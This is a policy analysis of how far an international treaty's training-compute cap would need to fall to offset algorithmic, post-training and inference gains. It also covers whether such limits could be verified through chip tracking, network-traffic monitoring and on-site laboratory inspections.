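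MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI and METR, has the largest budgets. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. For its public ranking, Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a separate run that cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Claude Opus 4.7 led at the time, solving 56% of tasks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, every model still failed on the most complex programs, despite budgets far larger than those of ordinary coding tests.

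Most of these comparisons are between older and newer models, and the newer model wasn't always trained with more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish training compute for the models that AISI tested, so nobody outside the companies can say how a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would do with 50 million tokens.

A model's ability to use a large inference budget depends partly on its post-training and on the software, or scaffold, that keeps long attempts on track. A cap on pre-training restricts neither. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a lower bound. If a model that complies with the cap plateaus at some budget today, better post-training or a better scaffold could therefore move the plateau to a larger budget without more pre-training compute.

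## How much lower, or faster-falling, a cap would have to be

Scaffolds, reasoning training and long inference seem to bring both one-off gains and gains that grow every year. Negotiators therefore need two numbers, a starting cap and a yearly rate of decline, but published estimates of AI progress often combine the two kinds of gain into one figure.

### Starting level and yearly decline

Suppose the parties want no new model to exceed an effective compute of E. On the day the treaty starts, enhancements and better methods multiply a legal model's training compute by G, and this multiplier then grows by a factor of g every year. After t years the cap has to be

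*cap = E / (G × g^t)*

A one-off gain raises G and lowers every year's cap by the same factor. A growing gain raises g, which makes the cap fall faster.

An error in G puts the cap off by a constant factor, while an error in g compounds each year. If the true gain is 30 and the parties allowed for 10, legal models will always have three times the intended effective compute. If gains grow sixfold a year and the cap falls only threefold, legal models will have twice the intended effective compute after one year and 32 times after five.

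The following numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a proposal. The parties decide that no new model should be stronger than a plain model trained with 10^25 FLOP. They allow for a one-off tenfold gain, the central estimate for reasoning training, so the cap starts at 10^24. Better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and the cap falls at the same rate. It reaches 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft stops requiring approval for a run, after

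*log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years*

If the gain from enhancements also doubles every year, which is a guess, the cap would have to fall sixfold a year and would reach 10^22 in about 2.6 years.

Users can also run a legal model for longer. At the 1.4 OOMs of inference per OOM of training that Ruiloba Portilla states, 100 times more tokens are worth

*10^(2/1.4) ≈ 27*

times more training. At the 1.16 that his token counts imply, they are worth about 53 times more. The parties would have to lower the starting cap by one of these factors:

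| What the starting cap allows for | Starting cap (FLOP) | Years to reach 10^22, falling 3× a year | Years to reach 10^22, falling 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold one-off gain | 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| The same, and 100 times more inference at a rate of 1.4 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| The same, and 100 times more inference at a rate of 1.16 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The inference rows hold only if scores keep rising up to 100 times more tokens. If scores level off at ten times more, the gain is about 5 or 7, and the cap can start at 1.9 × 10^23 or 1.4 × 10^23. Inference is a one-off gain as long as scores keep levelling off at the same token budget. If better post-training raises that budget every year, part of the inference gain belongs in the cap's rate of decline.

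The last two rows may also count the gain from longer thinking twice, because Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for reasoning models already includes a factor of about 3 from it. The gain from 100 times more inference is separate only if the parties measure that increase from the number of tokens a reasoning model normally uses. If they measure it from an ordinary model's short answers, they should divide by about 3 for the training and then by 27 or 53 for the inference. The cap would then start at about 1.2 × 10^23 or 6 × 10^22.

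A treaty would probably lower its cap in steps, and gains keep growing between the steps. To stay within the target until the next review, the parties have to set each cap for the gains they expect by then. With yearly reviews, as in Miotti's draft, the cap has to be lower by another factor of 3 or 6. With reviews three years apart, the factor is 27 or 216, unless someone has the power to lower the cap between reviews.

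### What the published rates already contain

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The paper assumes that each year's better methods lower a model's loss as much as a constant-factor increase in parameters and training data would. Loss doesn't reflect what scaffolds, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning add, so a negotiator who uses this rate has to add the gains from post-training and inference separately.

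The rate is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Its author, who worked on the 2024 paper, concedes that the paper treated every company as equally good at any given date. He also cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

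Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured abilities instead of loss. They fitted the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single capability scale, then related capability (C) to training compute (F):

*C = k × ln F + b*

Here k is what a model gains from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by about 0.3 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

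*e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6*

a year. The three families contain only twelve models, and the results range from 1 to 50 times a year depending on which family supplies k. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from every model with a known training compute, the rate dropped to 2.7.

This rate already includes some of the gains from post-training and long reasoning that a negotiator might want to add, because the capability scores include reasoning models at high effort, such as GPT-5 and o3. But Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled and scaffolds built for a single benchmark. Epoch AI describes the estimate as mostly pre-training progress with some post-training gains. If the parties doubled the sixfold rate to account for enhancements, the cap would reach 10^22 in 1.9 years instead of 2.6. If the data already included all of those gains, the cap would be 32 times too low after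 five years.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast capability rises when training compute stays fixed, which is close to what a constant cap would allow. Their main method gives about 0.3 units a year. A direct comparison of models trained with about 10^24 FLOP gives about the same rate, though it involves only a handful of models. At that rate, the best legal model under a constant cap would improve by about 0.6 units every two years, close to the 0.56 units by which GPT-5 at high effort outscored GPT-4.5.

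The highest published rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and is the top of the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, MIRI tracked how the least training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median drop across the scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Individual results ranged from 2 to about 30,000, so neither summary figure is precise. MIRI's best guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

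That figure includes nearly every gain described in the last three sections. MIRI counted improvements from post-training and distillation, and tested reasoning models at their highest effort. But its compute totals mostly cover pre-training alone and leave out inference. MIRI argues that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models, and that inference costs too little to stop someone who wants to do harm.

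Two of Alibaba's models show how much of such an estimate can come from longer reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, an elevenfold reduction, or about 47-fold a year. However, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also reports that the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, and the older one about 8.5 million. At Ruiloba Portilla's two exchange rates, seven times as many tokens are equivalent to 4 or 5 times as much training compute. That leaves a factor of 2 to 3 for better training, or roughly 3 to 5 times a year. The calculation is rough, because the exchange rates come from other models and the newer Qwen model also scored higher, but the result is close to the older estimates.

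A one-off gain can also inflate the measured yearly rate. In MIRI's data, the compute needed to reach a score of 25 fell 210-fold in the year from July 2024, a period that began before the first reasoning models. If reasoning training accounts for a tenfold gain that will not recur, the underlying rate for that score is 21-fold a year. A treaty that had already lowered its starting cap tenfold for reasoning, and then adopted a decline rate measured over this period, would lower the cap for the same gain again every year.

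The table compares the estimates. Its last column assumes a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls at the central rate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Post-training gains included | Inference gains included | Years to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3× | None | None | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6× | Some, without known distillation | Some | 2.6 |
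| Epoch AI's best guess | About 10× | Yes | Not stated | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Yes, with distillation | Yes, up to the highest reasoning setting | 1.7 to 1.1 |

Some estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, and treats inference-time scaling as a further source of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that give 3 to 4 times a year and notes that they agree well, but they measure different things. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and another tracks how fast the price of running a model falls, after correcting for competition and cheaper chips.

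### Choosing one way of counting

To set the decline rate, the parties could start with the threefold rate for pre-training and add whatever growth they had measured in enhancements, as the illustration does. Or they could adopt a rate that already covers everything, such as Epoch AI's tenfold guess. Adding enhancement growth to that rate would count it twice.

Even a comprehensive rate leaves out some of what a determined user can do, because benchmark scores rarely reflect the best scaffold, thousands of attempts at one problem, or very large token budgets. The small Qwen model used about 60 million tokens for the entire index, while the UK's AI Security Institute has let agents use 50 million on one attempt at one task. The parties would still need to lower the starting cap to account for these, by however much tests of legal models showed was needed.

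The right rate also depends on the treaty's other rules. MIRI's post distinguishes catching up with an existing capability from pushing the frontier forward. Catching up is often faster, because developers can train on a stronger model's answers and already know the goal is achievable. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a cap meant to hold new models at the level of a plain 10^25 model, since existing models have long passed that level. If the treaty bans training on the outputs of models above the cap, a rate that excludes gains from distillation fits better.

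That choice may matter less than it seems. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, their estimate was about 5 times a year, no higher than before. They warn that companies often don't disclose whether a model is distilled, so neither version cleanly separates distilled models from the rest. Distillation also stops helping once a student matches its teacher, so after legal models had caught up with the best systems from before the treaty, only new methods could take them further.

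All these rates come from years in which developers were using more and more compute, and that growth may have produced part of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods to see where the gains came from. The LSTM, the design that preceded the transformer, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave the same gain at every scale.

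If the best methods work better at large scale, lowering a cap tenfold reduces a model's effective compute by more than tenfold, and future methods would add less than past ones did. The parties could then lower the cap more slowly than past rates suggest. But Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^24 cap, and they extrapolated from there. Epoch AI thinks better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and it is unclear whether gains from data also shrink at small scale.

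In the same experiments, multiplying the separate effects of all the improvements predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. These improvements were all changes to pre-training, and it is unknown whether pre-training gains overlap as heavily with those from scaffolds and reinforcement learning. Even so, a negotiator who multiplies every published gain will almost certainly set the cap lower than the target requires.

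A prediction in MIRI's post can be used to check the rate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. MIRI predicted that within a year some model would score 65 after about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a sceptical commenter expected about 3 × 10^23. If either forecast is right, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have banned the DeepSeek model in 2025 but allowed a similarly capable one a year later. The deadline passed in September 2026, so anyone with the compute estimates can now test both forecasts, provided they score the models on the same version of the index.

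### When a lower number is no longer enough

Lowering the cap does not affect existing models. In the illustration, an existing model trained with 10^26 FLOP that gets the same tenfold gain has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the target. The parties might accept this because they have tested the model. But if enhancements double its effective compute every year, it will reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the time the cap has fallen to 10^22, while every new model stays at 10^25. The gain would probably level off before then, but until it does, only limits on post-training, inference or access can slow its growth.

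The parties also cannot time scheduled cuts to match a sudden advance. An overnight gain as large as the transformer's, 7.2-fold, would put a cap that falls threefold a year about 1.8 years behind. The parties could start the cap 7.2 times lower in case of such an advance, but that would penalise everyone if none came. Otherwise they need to notice the jump quickly and make an emergency cut.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could provide the warning. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. If the pace doubled from the sixfold rate, a three-month delay would leave the cap only about 1.6 times too high. But the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated pace had not changed, and governments would soon tire of unnecessary emergency cuts. It also needs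 public scores, so it would miss a technique that one company kept secret.

The last limit is the smallest cluster that inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues point out that if methods improve threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored also has to shrink threefold a year. At that rate, the 16-H100 limit in their draft would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in about a year and a half at the sixfold rate. After that, the cap could still be lowered, but nobody could enforce it.

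Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once others know it. In the illustration, a cap without research limits works for a little longer, somewhere between one and four years. Lowering the starting cap to allow for existing gains shortens that period. Each tenfold reduction uses up about 2.1 years of a threefold annual decline, or 1.3 years of a sixfold one.

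## Whether limits on post-training and inference could be verified

A falling cap becomes unenforceable once a forbidden run fits on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. A limit on post-training starts closer to that point because it forbids smaller runs, and a limit on inference may have to cover computations that a few chips can finish in less than an hour.

### How small a run inspectors would have to find

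Scher and colleagues would verify their limits by controlling chips. Under their draft, any linked chips with more combined computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

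The rule also limits how fast anyone can train outside the declared facilities. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed, which for an H100 comes to about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Sixteen of them would need 7.3 days for a run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval. A run of 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training, would take

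*10^23 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 seconds*

or about 73 days. The 10^24 cap on training would take two years to reach, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". Ten weeks is much less of an obstacle, so the cluster rule protects the cap better than it protects the post-training limit. They suggest that the coalition might have to lower the cluster limit to 8 H100s. That would double these times, but governments would then have to find clusters half as large, which are harder to locate.

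The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and smaller computations. The last row assumes that a model uses 10^12 FLOP per token and has the 50-million-token budget that AISI gave its agents. The times in that row are lower bounds, because chips run well below this speed during inference and a single attempt cannot use thousands of chips efficiently.

| Computation | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
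|---|---|---|---|
| Training run at MIRI's cap (10^24 FLOP) | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Post-training run at MIRI's limit (10^23 FLOP) | 73 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| Post-training run a thousandth the size of the cap (10^21 FLOP) | 18 hours | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One long attempt at a task (5 × 10^19 FLOP) | 53 minutes | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |

How much this matters depends on the size of the facilities that governments can find. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. For each task, they look for the threshold at which the available methods stop working. Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the threshold falls, while tracking new chips stays feasible at low thresholds because a handful of companies make the essential parts.

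Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because these need large and distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller facilities look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open-source analysis, in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but they could not rule out a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if a government were actively hiding it.

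Sales and ownership records would help verify such limits. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. About 10,000 of those could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in little more than a day.

Their comparison of proposed thresholds shows that some treaties depend much more than others on finding small facilities. The last column below adds how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each training ban's threshold.

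| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Other hard limits | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Time to reach the ban on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s | 28 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | None | None stated | 12 days |
| Miotti (*A Narrow Path*) | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s; modifications that raise capability | 3.2 years |
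| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100s. The number needed depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. A cap of 10^27 FLOP easily meets this condition, because a facility small enough to escape satellites would need years to exceed it. MIRI's cap does not meet it, so MIRI's scheme relies on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and domestic police to find clusters that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

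Aguirre's speed limit is easy to check by the same standard, since a system would need about 101,000 H100s to break it, and a facility of that size is hard to conceal. A limit on compute per task would be very hard to check, because somebody with a public model and 16 H100s could exceed any useful per-task limit within a day, and inspectors would have no reason to visit.

### Telling training from inference

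Most AI chips are in large data centres, so inspectors would know where the chips are but would still have to find out what they are being used for. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so chips in declared facilities would be constantly busy with lawful inference. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the checks inside such facilities technically sufficient, partly because inspectors who remain in doubt can cut the power. Cutting the power would guarantee compliance but would also stop the lawful inference. To enforce a limit on post-training without stopping that inference, inspectors would have to distinguish between the two when they involve the same models and chips.

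Network traffic is a promising way to tell pre-training from inference. In pre-training, many copies of the model work on different text, and after each step they have to combine their proposed changes to the parameters. Copies that answer customers' questions have nothing to exchange. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in traffic for a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, whose 671 billion parameters take up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every 10 seconds during training handles about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second. During inference, the same group, with 72 chips that each write 10,000 tokens a second, would handle only about 1.4 million bytes per second. A treaty could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips to a speed that suits inference but makes large-scale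 training very slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether traffic between machines can distinguish training from inference, using two machines with four chips in total. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the machines, while answering text queries produced around 10 kilobytes per second. Of the inference tasks, image generation came closest to their proposed limit of one megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. A training method designed to communicate less cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but their monitor still flagged it. The experiment was tiny, and the monitoring software ran on equipment that the inspected party would control, so the result offers no assurance against a dishonest operator.

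Reinforcement learning weakens this signal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that it combines a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training, and they leave open whether limits on network traffic would prevent it. While a model writes thousands of attempts at a problem, its chips behave much as they do when serving customers. The updates that follow need more communication, but they may be brief. Their limit also doesn't restrict training within a single group of chips, which matters more for a post-training run than for a pre-training run a hundred times larger. The signal is therefore strongest for large pre-training runs, which are already the easiest to find.

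*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates numerical precision as an unreliable way to tell training from inference, because developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although some people expect training to need more precise numbers. It gives a better rating to monitoring chips' memory for changes in a model's parameters, and estimates that this method would take less than three years to develop. The method should detect reinforcement learning better than monitoring network traffic does, since an update changes the parameters no matter how much inference came before it. It would not detect a model that was writing training data for another model.

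Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers using data on power, network and chip activity have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy. Researchers got that result in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who try to fool them. With thousands of lawful jobs a day, even a 5% error rate would also give inspectors many false alarms.

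### How soon the tools could be ready

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort.

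The difference probably comes mostly from how much cheating and secrecy each assumes. Harack and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers can train large models across scattered small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules must cover even secret military uses of AI. Their plan would put special verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked. That centre would test each side's claims about its computations without revealing the underlying data to the other.

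Ansari gives a slower timeline. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate he cites, and another four years to become widespread enough. The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Counting operations alone would do less to verify a post-training limit than a cap on speed, because a counter registers the same operations whether the chip is training a model or running one.

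*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals are too coarse to stop covert development, even if both sides trust them. Inspectors could know how many operations went into a model, or what share of a data centre's compute went to training, and still know little about what the operator was doing. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more detailed check, in which the operator would commit in advance to records of its work and inspectors would recompute a random sample of that work on separate machines. The records could identify each pass through a model and the hardware that performed it, so inspectors could check whether a job was inference and whether it used an approved model.

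Such a system could in principle verify limits on both post-training and inference. But it would cover only facilities that inspectors can enter, and it would have to handle records of what customers ask. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. AI companies already monitor inference for misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough that monitoring is.

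### Inspectors inside laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, think governments could start without any of this technology. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes Whole-Lab Inspection. The United States and China would each have inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations.

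Inspectors with this access could tell whether a job was reinforcement learning by reading the code that launched it, rather than inferring it from network traffic. They could also enforce rules that cannot be stated as a limit on FLOP. Choussat and Khoja suggest measuring how much post-training improves a model's capability and efficiency, and blocking the model's release or banning the training tasks involved if the gain is too large. Inspectors could see which skills a dataset is meant to teach, and might permit training for safety or medicine while forbidding other kinds. They could also monitor how much compute a company uses for inference in its own research and limit how long its AI agents work unsupervised.

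A rule based on measured gains would cover small post-training runs that add a great deal of capability, but inspectors would have to make many more judgements than under a limit of 10^23 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors could disagree about whether a dataset teaches medical diagnosis or general reasoning, and each side would suspect the other of using such disputes to hold back its companies.

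The proposal also works only for companies that inspectors know about. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments could audit chip manufacturers and compare total production with the computing power that companies declare. They think this would establish with confidence how many chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that locating the chips is harder than counting them. Neither inspectors nor chip audits would reach the many small groups that can post-train a public model on a few chips. A limit on post-training would therefore be most reliable at the leading companies, which also have the newest models and the most compute.

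### Objections about secrecy and intrusion

An inspector who can read a company's code can also copy its ideas. Choussat and Khoja expect inspections to add little to what already leaks from AI companies. Employees move between rivals, companies publish research and share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies or hackers could probably get most of the rest.

Today's companies already leak secrets, but many of those leaks are slow and partial, while inspection would give a rival state organised access to everything at once. Inspection could also weaken the treaty itself, because if inspectors carried efficient training methods home, any secret project there would need less compute. Companies could reduce the risk by showing inspectors the records without letting them take copies, as MIRI's draft requires for training data, but they could still remember what they read.

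Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. Scher and colleagues cite similar precedents, including hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the START I treaty and the two resident inspectors that American regulators place at every commercial nuclear power plant. The arms-control inspections show that rival states can accept foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. But counting warheads reveals little about how to build one, whereas the logs of a post-training run come close to being instructions for repeating it.

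Some checks threaten privacy less than others. Reports of how much data passes between chips don't contain customers' questions, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list as an advantage of their method. Recomputing samples of inference requires access to the content, so it would need protections like those Harack and colleagues propose. Whole-Lab Inspection would also reduce employees' privacy. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their staff's screens and keystrokes, but employees may reasonably object more when a foreign government can see the recordings.

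Some critics worry that governments could use the same powers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that uncontrolled development of superintelligence would concentrate power much more. They add that states could limit the danger by sharing control of the system and defining inspectors' authority narrowly. The strength of this reply depends on how likely superintelligence is. It is also stronger for monitoring a few large training runs than for monitoring everyday inference, which would affect far more people.

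Military and intelligence data centres may be the hardest to verify. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues warn that other parties may see this as unfair. These sites would also rely most on chip-based monitoring, and MIRI cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Until better hardware exists, a government would have to choose between admitting inspectors to these sites, switching off the AI chips there, and asking its rivals to accept weaker evidence.
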